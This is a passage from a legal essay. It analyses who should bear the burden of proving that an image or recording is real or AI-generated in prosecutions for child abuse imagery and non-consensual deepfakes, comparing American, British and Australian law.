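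Arnold also cited a 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. Fewer than one percent of the files Thorn sampled from communities devoted to abuse material were both computer-generated and photorealistic, and people could recognise even the best of these as synthetic. That figure made it unlikely that a synthetic image had been mistaken for a real one in Schram's case. It will not support the same conclusion about a file made in 2026, or about a defendant who had image-generation software on his computer.

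Suppose jurors would accept 95 percent of real images and 60 percent of synthetic ones as real (these figures are invented). If 1 percent of images of the kind in question are synthetic, an image that jurors accept has about a 0.6 percent chance of being synthetic. If half are synthetic, the chance is about 39 percent, and the jurors' impression falls far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

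A defendant today could offer the kind of evidence that Schram lacked, such as Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's finding that adults tell real images from AI-generated ones no better than chance. A prosecutor could reply that the images in the case were easier to judge, but this would be hard to check because the law makes it almost impossible for researchers to test volunteers on illegal pictures.

Prosecutors who expect the defense to argue that an image is synthetic can use evidence from outside the image to show that the child is real. Investigators keep hashes of known abuse files, so they can check whether a file on a suspect's computer matches one that police recorded years earlier. A file that matches one from 2012 cannot have come from a generator released in 2022. An officer from the original investigation may also be able to testify that she met the child. Neither method helps with a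 file that police have never seen, and in those cases a child may still be in danger.

Prosecutors can rely on an identified victim without naming her in court, because section 2252A(e) lets the judge keep her name out of the trial unless there is good cause to reveal it. If the government asks, the judge must also tell jurors not to draw any conclusion from the missing name when they decide whether the child is real.

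Sometimes the evidence on a computer lets prosecutors separate images of real children from AI-generated ones before trial. In a case tried in June 2026 in Springfield, Missouri, they charged a man under the child pornography law for images of real children and under the obscenity law for AI-generated images. Data on his computer showed that he had used an AI image website, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The jury convicted him.

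A defendant may also admit that the child is real but say he thought the picture was AI-generated. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994) that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the person shown was a minor. The Court had no reason then to consider a defendant who mistook a photograph for an AI-generated image. This argument will sound more plausible as synthetic images become more common. The defendant's messages or search terms may be the best evidence against it.

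### The obscenity offence

Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers a picture of any kind, including a cartoon, and does not require that "the minor depicted" exist. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that the child is real, but jurors must decide whether the picture is obscene. An alternative part of the offence covers certain graphic images that lack serious value, without requiring the rest of the *Miller* test, and is more open to constitutional challenge.

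The prison terms are the same as for images of real children. Someone who distributes or receives an obscene image faces 5 to 20 years for a first offence, and someone who possesses one faces up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the image involves a child under 12. If a prosecutor cannot prove that a child is real, charging obscenity instead may therefore leave the sentencing range unchanged.

In 2025, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene cartoons, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children in them are real or fictional. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defendant's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the statute, stressing that the picture involved no real or realistic person.

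### Anderegg and possession at home

Steven Anderegg's case tests how far section 1466A applies to AI-generated images. Prosecutors in Wisconsin allege that he used Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, to make realistic sexual images of children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages in October 2023. A grand jury charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16.

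In Anderegg's case, the government conceded that the images do not show an actual child and that it cannot link them to one. Anderegg argued that he had a right to possess them at home under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene films in his own house. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the other three.

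The Seventh Circuit affirmed on 25 August 2026, in an opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government first pointed out that the federal offence requires a link to interstate commerce, such as a computer that had crossed state lines. Judge Lee answered that this requirement exists mainly to give Congress authority over the crime, and that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government then argued that *Stanley* protects only images of adults. Lee found that the *Stanley* decision depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

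The government's best precedent was *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), in which the Supreme Court let states punish people for privately possessing sexual abuse images of real children. The Court's reasons were to protect the children in the pictures and destroy the market for exploiting children. Anderegg's pictures showed no real children. The Supreme Court had rejected the government's remaining arguments in 2002, including the difficulty of telling real images from virtual ones. Lee noted that the government had offered no stronger evidence this time of a link between virtual images and child abuse, and that the court's own review of the research was inconclusive.

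The ruling covers only obscene, wholly virtual images that a person keeps at home, and prosecutors conceded that they would base the possession charge on home possession alone. The production, distribution and transfer charges can go ahead, so Anderegg could still face long prison terms. The ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

It makes an image's origin more important in those courts. Keeping an obscene picture at home is a federal crime there if the child is real, but may not be if the child is wholly virtual. A defendant charged only with possession therefore has a strong reason to claim that the image is entirely computer-generated, which is the tactic O'Connor feared. If the charge requires a real minor, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the child is real.

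Lee wrote separately, joined by Judge Kolar, to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. He cited Justice Clarence Thomas's 2002 view that the government might one day have a compelling interest in regulating some virtual images if technology made it impossible to prove that real ones were real. He also cited a warning from the campaign group Enough Abuse that offenders may alter photographs of real abuse to look computer-generated. A picture with obvious signs of AI could therefore still record a crime. Investigators would need the original file to prove it, because a detector that correctly found AI processing would not show whether the picture began as a photograph of a real child.

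Wisconsin has its own new law covering virtual images. Prosecutors in Waukesha County charged an Illinois man with three counts of possession under it, and his defence raised constitutional objections (Ramirez, 2026, *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law*). A Wisconsin state judge does not have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but must follow *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*.

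### Photographs and pseudo-photographs in Britain

Parliament removed most of the dispute about an image's origin in England and Wales in 1994, two years before Congress tried to do the same. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended, makes it an offence to make or distribute "an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child". A pseudo-photograph is an image, made by any means, that "appears to be a photograph". If it gives the impression of showing a child, the court treats it as showing one. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 covers possession.

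Prosecutors can charge an image as a "photograph or pseudo-photograph". Claiming that AI made the picture then doesn't help the defendant, because jurors can convict if they are sure that it is one or the other. They decide whether it is indecent by ordinary standards of propriety, which is a lower threshold than obscenity.

In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that parts of two photographs taped together were not a pseudo-photograph, because the item plainly did not look like a single photograph. Cartoons and drawings fall under a separate offence, which Parliament created in 2009.

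Whether an image is real or AI-generated can still matter when the person shown may be an adult. A real photograph of a 20-year-old woman who looks 15 is not a photograph of a child, and proof of her age should defeat the charge. If AI produced the same picture, no real person's age can be proved, and the outcome depends on whether the picture gives the impression of a child. A defendant would therefore want to show that the picture is real, and would have to find the woman.

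Whether the child is real may also affect the sentence. In *R v Oliver* (2002), the Court of Appeal advised judges to generally treat pseudo-photographs as less serious than photographs of real children. Sentencing guidelines have since replaced that decision's scheme, but a judge may still treat harm to a real child as making an offence more serious. If the parties disagree about a fact that would significantly change the sentence, the judge can hear evidence, and must be sure of the prosecution's version before relying on it. The prosecution may therefore have to prove after conviction that the child is real, even if it did not have to prove this at trial.

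Congress could not simply copy the British wording, because "appears to be a photograph" of a child is very close to "appears to be" of a minor, the phrase the Supreme Court struck down in 2002. Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment as American courts apply it, so Parliament could punish someone for a realistic image even when no child was involved in making it.

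## Who should have to prove synthetic origin

A legislature writing an offence about deepfakes of adults could copy Britain's rule on indecent images of children, under which prosecutors do not have to prove at trial whether a picture is real. It could instead make one side prove where the image came from, and the choice matters most when the evidence is weak.

Suppose that in each of 100 trials the jurors think there is a 75 percent chance that the defendant's video is fake, and that 75 of the videos are fake. If the prosecution has to prove fakery beyond a reasonable doubt, the jurors should acquit all 100 defendants, including the 75 who posted fakes. If each defendant has to prove that the video is real, the jurors should convict all 100, including the 25 who posted genuine videos.

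### Four people charged over the same clip

Suppose a clip shows a council official taking a bribe. The official swears that it never happened, and prosecutors charge somebody with posting a fake. That person could be:

- a whistleblower, who filmed a real bribe on a phone she has since lost
- a forger, who made the clip on a private computer and then destroyed the computer
- a file holder, who says he filmed the bribe and alone has the original file that would show whether he did
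- a sharer, who found a fake clip online and reposted it, believing it was real

The table applies six versions of the offence to each person. A conviction counts as wrong if the person did not knowingly pass off a fake.

| Design | Whistleblower | Forger | File holder | Sharer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution proves the clip is fake | Acquitted, unless jurors mistake a real clip for a fake | Wrongly freed | Wrongly freed if he faked it and police can't get the file | Acquitted if the law requires knowledge |
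| Offence depends on how the clip looks | Wrongly convicted | Convicted | Convicted, wrongly if the clip is real | Wrongly convicted |
| Either origin suffices | Wrongly convicted | Convicted | Convicted, wrongly if the clip is real | Wrongly convicted |
| Real origin is a defence | Wrongly convicted, because she lost the phone | Convicted | Usually the right result, because he can produce the file | Wrongly convicted unless the law also requires knowledge |
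| Jurors may infer fakery from stated facts | At risk if the stated facts happen to fit her | Wrongly freed if he left none of those facts behind | Depends on what else police find | Acquitted if the law requires knowledge |
| Origin matters only at sentencing | Wrongly convicted | Convicted | Convicted, wrongly if the clip is real | Wrongly convicted |

The outcome for the sharer depends mostly on whether the prosecution must prove that he knew the clip was fake. If it doesn't have to, he can be convicted even when the prosecution bears the whole burden of proving that the clip is synthetic.

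Several of the wrong convictions would be justified if the clip were a sex video that a former partner posted without consent. The exposure harms the woman in it whether the video is real or fake, and a man who posts a genuine one isn't exposing wrongdoing as a whistleblower would.

### The American "digital forgery"

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It has one offence for authentic images and another for a "digital forgery", an intimate image created or altered with software or other technology that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". For a forgery, prosecutors must therefore prove both that the image was made or altered with technology and that it looks authentic. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person did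 not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in public or commercially, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. The maximum sentence for either offence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor.

The strongest argument for making the prosecution prove origin is that the state has subpoenas and search warrants, which most defendants lack. This requirement also protects people like Raffaela Spone, whom Pennsylvania police accused over a video that was probably genuine. The argument against it is that a careful forger can escape by leaving no traces.

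Requiring proof of both origin and appearance creates a further difficulty, because a visible flaw that helps to show an image is synthetic also helps the defendant argue that a reasonable person could tell it was fake. The first case to end in a conviction had this problem. Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that an Ohio woman who received AI-generated sex videos of herself thought they looked glossy and mismatched, and that the body was not like hers. A stranger would not know her body but might well notice the gloss. Records from a phone or an account avoid this conflict because they show where an image came from without pointing to faults in it.

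The prosecution had such records. In April 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio announced in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that James Strahler had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, along with more than 100 web-based models. According to Beck, he had also admitted to local police that he sent the messages. He pleaded guilty, so no jury considered what "indistinguishable" means.

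A trial would have been harder than the plea suggests, because Strahler had mixed real and synthetic images. His victim recognised some as photographs she had taken, but she had never seen others, which showed her changing her clothes. The forgery count covered only the synthetic images, so the prosecution would have had to separate them from the real ones. It could also have used only what he published after 19 May 2025, when the act became law, although the harassment had begun the previous December. Samantha Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced him to 15 years. Since the forgery count carries at most two years, most of that term must rest on his convictions for cyberstalking and for producing obscene images of child abuse.

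Two further cases may test the definition. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges that Arturo Hernandez posted albums in which ordinary photographs of women turn into sexual images of them. Such an album is strong evidence that the images are synthetic, but his lawyer could argue that nobody who watches the change happen would mistake the result for a real photograph. The prosecution could answer that the definition applies to each picture, viewed as a whole, and not to the album. Hernandez and the other defendant, Cornelius Shannon, are presumed innocent, and no trial has been reported.

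### The gap between the two American offences

Suppose jurors are certain that a man published a sexual image of his former wife to humiliate her, but think there is a 75 percent chance that the image is fake. They cannot convict him of publishing a forgery, because they have a reasonable doubt that it is one, or of publishing an authentic image, because they think it is probably fake. He goes free even though they are sure he committed one of the two offences.

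A man who posts a fake nude image of his former wife, believing it is a real leaked photograph, may also escape punishment. The act makes it unlawful to "knowingly publish a digital forgery", and American courts usually read "knowingly" as applying to each element that follows it. He did not know the image was a forgery, and the act's ban on publishing authentic images would not cover a fake.

A prosecutor could try to close both gaps by arguing that the first offence covers fakes too. Its heading refers to "authentic" images, but its text uses only the term "intimate visual depiction", and the act defines a forgery as one kind of intimate visual depiction. The act's removal rules support this reading, because they require websites to take down an "intimate visual depiction" within 48 hours of a valid request, and that phrase can hardly exclude deepfakes in a law named after them. But the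 second offence would add little if the first already covered forgeries. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the association of US state attorneys general, finds arguments both ways on the related question of whether an older federal right to sue over intimate images extends to forgeries.

Removing an image requires much less proof than punishing somebody for it. A person who asks a website to take down an image must identify it and state a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication, but she doesn't have to say whether it is real. A judge can let the government seize a whole site on probable cause. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names* reports that this happened to two sites that published fake nude images of famous women. A legislature can therefore help victims quickly without lowering the standard for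 a conviction.

### Britain's "purported intimate image"

Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines this as an image that appears to be a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state but "is not, or is not only, a photograph or film of the person". The prosecution therefore has to prove a negative, but only that the image is not simply a photograph or film of the person.

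The British definition doesn't mention AI. If a man films a lookalike and passes the film off as his former girlfriend, the offence as worded covers him, because the film appears to be of her and is not. The American definition of a forgery may not cover him, because nobody used software to alter anything. The British definition also covers a genuine photograph altered to remove clothing, because the result is "not only" a photograph of the person. Alterations count only if they add nudity, sexual activity or a new person, so retouching a real intimate picture is not a crime under this section.

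If the picture might be real, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. A man who kept an intimate photograph that his partner once let him take should not be convicted just because she now believes he generated it. If he took the photograph secretly, prosecutors would need to charge him with a different offence, such as voyeurism.

The same section makes it an offence to request a purported intimate image, "regardless of whether the purported intimate image is created". A prosecutor with the text of a request to a "nudify" service doesn't need an image, so its origin cannot be in dispute. This works well against customers but doesn't reach a forger who runs the software himself.

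Sharing is a separate offence that covers both real images and deepfakes, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. So English law requires proof that an image is false when the charge is making it, but not when the charge is sharing it. This division makes sense because taking a photograph and generating one are different acts, but the person shown is exposed in much the same way once either is online.

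### Judging an image only by its appearance

A legislature could stop requiring proof of origin and punish anyone who publishes an image that looks real to a reasonable person. Jurors can judge how an image looks for themselves, so neither side would need an expert. Forgers whose images can't be proved synthetic would no longer escape punishment.

If the law punished media for looking genuine, a whistleblower who released a real recording would be guilty. A crude fake would be lawful however much it hurt the person shown. The threshold would also move as viewers changed. In 2026 people doubted genuine speech more often than earlier listeners had, and a public that suspected everything might find nothing convincing enough to punish.

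A test based on how an image looks works better as an extra requirement, as in the Take It Down Act, where it excludes obvious cartoons. It can also stand alone when the harm comes from the image itself, as in Britain's rule on pseudo-photographs of children.

### Australia's offence for real and fake alike

According to Codea's *The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024*, Australia's federal law used to punish sharing private sexual material without consent as an aggravated form of another offence, and lawyers were unsure whether it covered deepfakes. The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* (2024) replaced it with an offence of using a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material of an adult without consent. Under the Act, it is "irrelevant" whether the material is unaltered or created with technology. The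 maximum penalty is six years in prison.

The prosecution must prove that the sender knew the person did not consent or was reckless about it, and a sender who never thought about consent counts as reckless. The jurors who were 75 percent sure that an image was fake could convict, because they would have no doubt about anything the prosecution had to prove. They could also convict the man who mistook a fake nude image of his former wife for a real one, because he meant to expose her and did.

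Mark Dreyfus, then Australia's attorney-general, described sharing deepfake sexual material as "degrading, humiliating and dehumanising for victims" (*Second Reading Speech, Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, 2024). That harm is the best argument for ignoring whether the material is synthetic, since a victim of a convincing fake has to face colleagues who have seen it, just as a victim of a real video does.

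A sender might say he thought the woman in the picture was entirely computer-generated. In a way, he has considered consent and concluded that there was nobody to ask. Whether jurors should call that reckless depends on how good his reasons were, and the act doesn't address this question. This is the sharer's problem again, except that the mistake is about whether a person exists.

Treating real and synthetic media alike becomes dangerous outside sexual material. An offence of posting any humiliating clip without the consent of the person shown would protect a corrupt official from a whistleblower who posts real footage. Australia limits this danger by covering only sexual poses, sexual activity and intimate body parts, and by exempting material that a reasonable person would consider acceptable to send. To rely on an exemption, the defendant must meet an "evidential burden" by pointing to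 evidence that suggests a reasonable possibility that it applies. The prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it does not.

### Making the defendant prove that a recording is real

The best argument for a reverse burden is that the person who holds the file could settle the question in a minute by producing it, while the police may spend months trying to open his phone. If he had to prove that the clip was real, an honest holder would do so, but a forger could not.

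The whistleblower told the truth but lost her phone, and she is one of the 25 genuine posters whom jurors would convict in the 100 trials at the start. Someone who only shared a genuine clip is even worse off, because he never had the original. The affirmative defence for some child abuse images, in section 2252A(c) of the US criminal code, has the same weakness for people who only downloaded a picture.

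The US Constitution limits this design. In *In re Winship* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt every fact necessary to constitute the crime. In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), it struck down a Maine rule that made a murder defendant prove he had killed in the heat of passion. Maine's definition of murder included malice, the opposite of acting in the heat of passion, so the rule made the defendant disprove part of the crime.

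Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar New York rule. Gordon Patterson had killed a man his estranged wife had started seeing again. To reduce the crime from murder to manslaughter, he had to prove that he acted under extreme emotional disturbance. New York's definition of murder required an intentional killing but not malice, so the disturbance did not contradict anything the state had to prove. *The Restoration of In re Winship*, a law review comment on the case, argues that the decision should have been unremarkable for this reason.

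A law that defines the crime as "publishing a fake" and makes the defendant prove that the video is real would fail under *Mullaney*, because "real" is the opposite of "fake". A law that defines the crime as "publishing a damaging video that looks genuine", with real origin as a defence, fits the wording of *Patterson*. The two laws would produce the same trials, which supports Justice Powell's objection in *Patterson* that legislatures could avoid the constitutional rule through drafting.

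The First Amendment rules out much of that approach. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California made veterans who wanted a tax exemption prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Supreme Court held that the state could not place that burden on speakers, because people unsure of proving their case would avoid lawful speech. A whistleblower without her phone would have the same reason to stay silent. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Court raised a similar concern about putting the burden of proof on the defendant.

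### How English courts treat reverse burdens

English judges give more weight to fairness than to how a statute defines the crime. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence but allows some burdens of proof on defendants within reasonable limits. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges can read a statute that tells a defendant to "prove" something as requiring only some evidence of it.

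Most of the judges in *R v Lambert* (2001) preferred to read the law as placing less than a full burden of proof on a man caught with a bag of cocaine who said he did not know it held drugs. He faced a possible life sentence, and his knowledge was close to the centre of the crime. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords accepted a full burden on a drunk man found in his car, who had to prove that he was unlikely to drive. The penalty was much lower, and he knew better than anyone whether he planned to drive.

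The British offence of creating intimate images has one reverse burden, which requires the defendant to "prove" that he had a reasonable excuse. *Sheldrake* suggests that the courts might accept this, because the maximum prison term is currently six months and the defendant knows why he made the image. Parliament has required the government to review the provision within two years. Requiring him to prove that the image was a real photograph would be harder to justify, because it would concern the central fact of the offence.

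Magistrates try this offence without a jury, and an old procedural rule in their courts requires defendants to prove any "exception" they rely on. A prosecutor might argue that "is not a photograph" is such an exception. The better view is that these words are part of the offence's definition, because a real photograph is not a purported one.

Other legal powers can put more direct pressure on the file holder. British police can require a suspect to disclose a password, and refusing is a crime. English jurors may sometimes draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, although they cannot convict him on silence alone. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment prevents jurors from treating a defendant's silence at trial as evidence of guilt, and courts disagree about forced disclosure of passcodes. The Fifth Amendment therefore leaves an American legislature fewer ways to make the file holder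 produce his file, but it also makes a reverse burden more likely to be unconstitutional.

### Letting jurors infer that a recording is fake

A statute could leave the burden on the prosecution and tell jurors that they may infer fakery from certain facts, such as the defendant uploading the victim's voice to a cloning service shortly before the recording appeared.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered this kind of rule in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979). Police had stopped a car for speeding and found two loaded handguns in the open handbag of a 16-year-old passenger. New York let jurors infer from the guns' presence that all four people in the car possessed them. The Court upheld the inference on those facts because jurors remained free to reject it. The Court said such an inference needs only a "rational connection", with the inferred fact "more likely than not to flow from"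 the proved one. Courts treat a presumption more strictly when jurors have to accept it. In *Carella v. California* (1989), a judge told jurors that a person who kept a rental car too long "shall be presumed" to have embezzled it, and the Supreme Court held that such instructions undermine the presumption of innocence.

The "more likely than not" test gives weak protection when jurors start out thinking a recording is about as likely to be fake as genuine. Suppose a statute lets them infer that a recording is fake because the original file is missing and, hypothetically, 95 percent of fakes and 80 percent of genuine forwarded clips lack an original. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so jurors who began at even odds would reach a 54 percent probability that the recording is fake. That passes the test, although the missing file is almost worthless as evidence. A legislature should allow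 this inference only from facts that are rare when a recording is genuine.

A good list would stop jurors from dismissing strong circumstantial evidence because no expert can see a flaw in the picture. In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, Nesson (1979) argues against the whole technique because it weakens the features of a criminal trial that make the public respect verdicts. His objection has force here, since prosecutors can already show jurors evidence of a cloning account and explain why it matters. A statute adds an official suggestion that this evidence is enough, and jurors may give that suggestion more weight than the facts deserve. The list also doesn't help against a forger who destroyed his computer and left none of the listed evidence.

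### Leaving origin to the sentence

Even if jurors do not have to decide where an image came from, the judge may still want to know, because its origin can affect how serious the conduct was. Secretly filming someone involves an extra intrusion. Making a fake takes deliberate effort and may persuade people that the event it shows happened.

Legislatures have not agreed on whether authentic or forged intimate images are worse. The Take It Down Act sets the same maximum sentence for publishing either kind, but threatening to publish an authentic image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, while threatening to publish a forged one carries up to 18 months. Someone who threatens to post nude pictures but has none, real or fake, fits neither category neatly.

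In Australia, the maximum sentence rises from six years to seven if the sender was "responsible for the creation or alteration" of the material. This applies even to a man who secretly filmed a genuine video and sent it, so the longer sentence depends on who made the material, not on whether it is synthetic. If jurors are unsure whether he made it, they can still convict him of the basic offence.

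The defendant in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) had fired shots into a Black family's home. The judge found it more likely than not that he had acted out of racial bias, and sentenced him to 12 years for an offence with a ten-year maximum. The Supreme Court held that any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction, must go to the jury and be proved beyond a reasonable doubt. An American legislature therefore could not set a two-year maximum for publishing an image and let a judge raise it to five years by finding that AI made the image.

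When sentencing within the statutory maximum, an American judge can generally rely on facts that are more likely than not true. A judge who is 75 percent sure that a man committed forgery could therefore sentence him as a forger, although jurors who were only that sure could not have convicted him of it. An English judge has to be sure of such a fact, so would give the defendant the benefit of the doubt.

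Deciding origin at sentencing prevents a dispute about software from freeing someone who plainly exposed a victim. But if posting an authentic image could be lawful, the jury never decides the fact that separates a crime from a truthful post. A whistleblower who posted an authentic image would still have a conviction, even if her sentence were lenient.

### From 75 percent to 99 percent

Suppose jurors start at even odds that the clip is fake, and an expert testifies that a detector with a likelihood ratio of 3 flagged it. The odds become 3 to 1, a 75 percent probability. Prosecutors then produce account records, such as a record of the official's face being uploaded to a video generator. If these records are 50 times as probable if the clip is fake as if it is genuine, and are independent of the detector's result, the odds become 150 to 1, or about 99 percent.

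The detector adds little, because the records alone would bring the jurors to 98 percent. The records must also be evidence of how the clip was made, not only of who posted it.

Even odds are a generous place for the prosecution to start, because jurors are not supposed to treat the charge itself as evidence.

| Starting probability that the clip is fake | After the detector flag | After the account records |
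|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 10% | 25% | 94% |
| 1% | 3% | 60% |

Courts have refused to say which of these figures is enough. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada trial judge had told prospective jurors that reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein asked his fellow federal judges in Brooklyn for a figure. Their answers ranged from 76 to 95 percent, and one judge would not give a number.

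A fixed probability threshold for conviction would cause trouble even if judges could agree on one. Suppose 98 of every 100 videos on a website are fake, and the prosecution proves only that a man reposted a video from the site. The probability that his video is fake is 98 percent, but there is no evidence about that video in particular. If the 98 percent figure were enough, prosecutors could convict everyone who reposted anything from the site, including those who reposted genuine videos, and would have no reason to look for account records.

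Jurors' starting estimates of the probability that the media is synthetic are another obstacle. Two careful jurors who accept every figure the expert gives can end at 99 and 60 percent because their starting estimates differed, and no witness can tell them which estimate was right.

A crime also has several elements, and judges tell jurors to be satisfied on each one, but do not tell them to multiply the probabilities. If jurors were 95 percent sure of each of four independent elements, the probability that all four were true would be about 81 percent. In a deepfake case, jurors who are nearly certain that a clip is synthetic may still not know who made it, what that person knew or why they posted it.

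### When the prosecution should have to prove falsity

The prosecution should have to prove that a recording is false whenever a true one would be lawful to publish. The clip of the bribe is the clearest case. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a district attorney who had criticised local judges. It held that a state may not punish true statements about how officials do their public work, and may punish false ones only if the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the risk. An American law against damaging deepfakes of officials therefore has to protect both the whistleblower who publishes a real clip and the person who shares a fake one in good faith. Forgers who can't be traced will sometimes go free under this rule, but it avoids jailing whistleblowers whose recordings are real.

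Fraud also depends on falsity. So does fabricating evidence, as the Texas informant did, or inventing a statement to mislead voters. In each case the wrong is making someone believe something untrue, and whether the person used AI matters much less. A mimic who imitates a chief executive on the phone to obtain money commits the same fraud as a caller who uses voice-cloning software.

Offences covering sexual exposure, threats and harassment needn't require proof that the media is fake. A man who demands money to keep an intimate video private causes the same fear whether the video is real or fake, and his victim may be unable to tell which it is. For these offences Australia's approach is the best of the six, provided the prosecution still has to prove that the sender knew of, or was reckless about, the lack of consent. American prosecutors would lose fewer cases if Congress merged the Take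 It Down Act's two publication offences.

American law on child abuse images is an exception, because the prosecution usually has to prove that the child was real.

Even where falsity is an element, a legislature should avoid defining it as "made by AI". An editor can reverse the meaning of a real confession by cutting the word "not", without using any AI. New Hampshire's law comes closer to the right element, because it depends on whether the person said or did what the recording shows. Witnesses, phone records and an original recording are most useful on that question.
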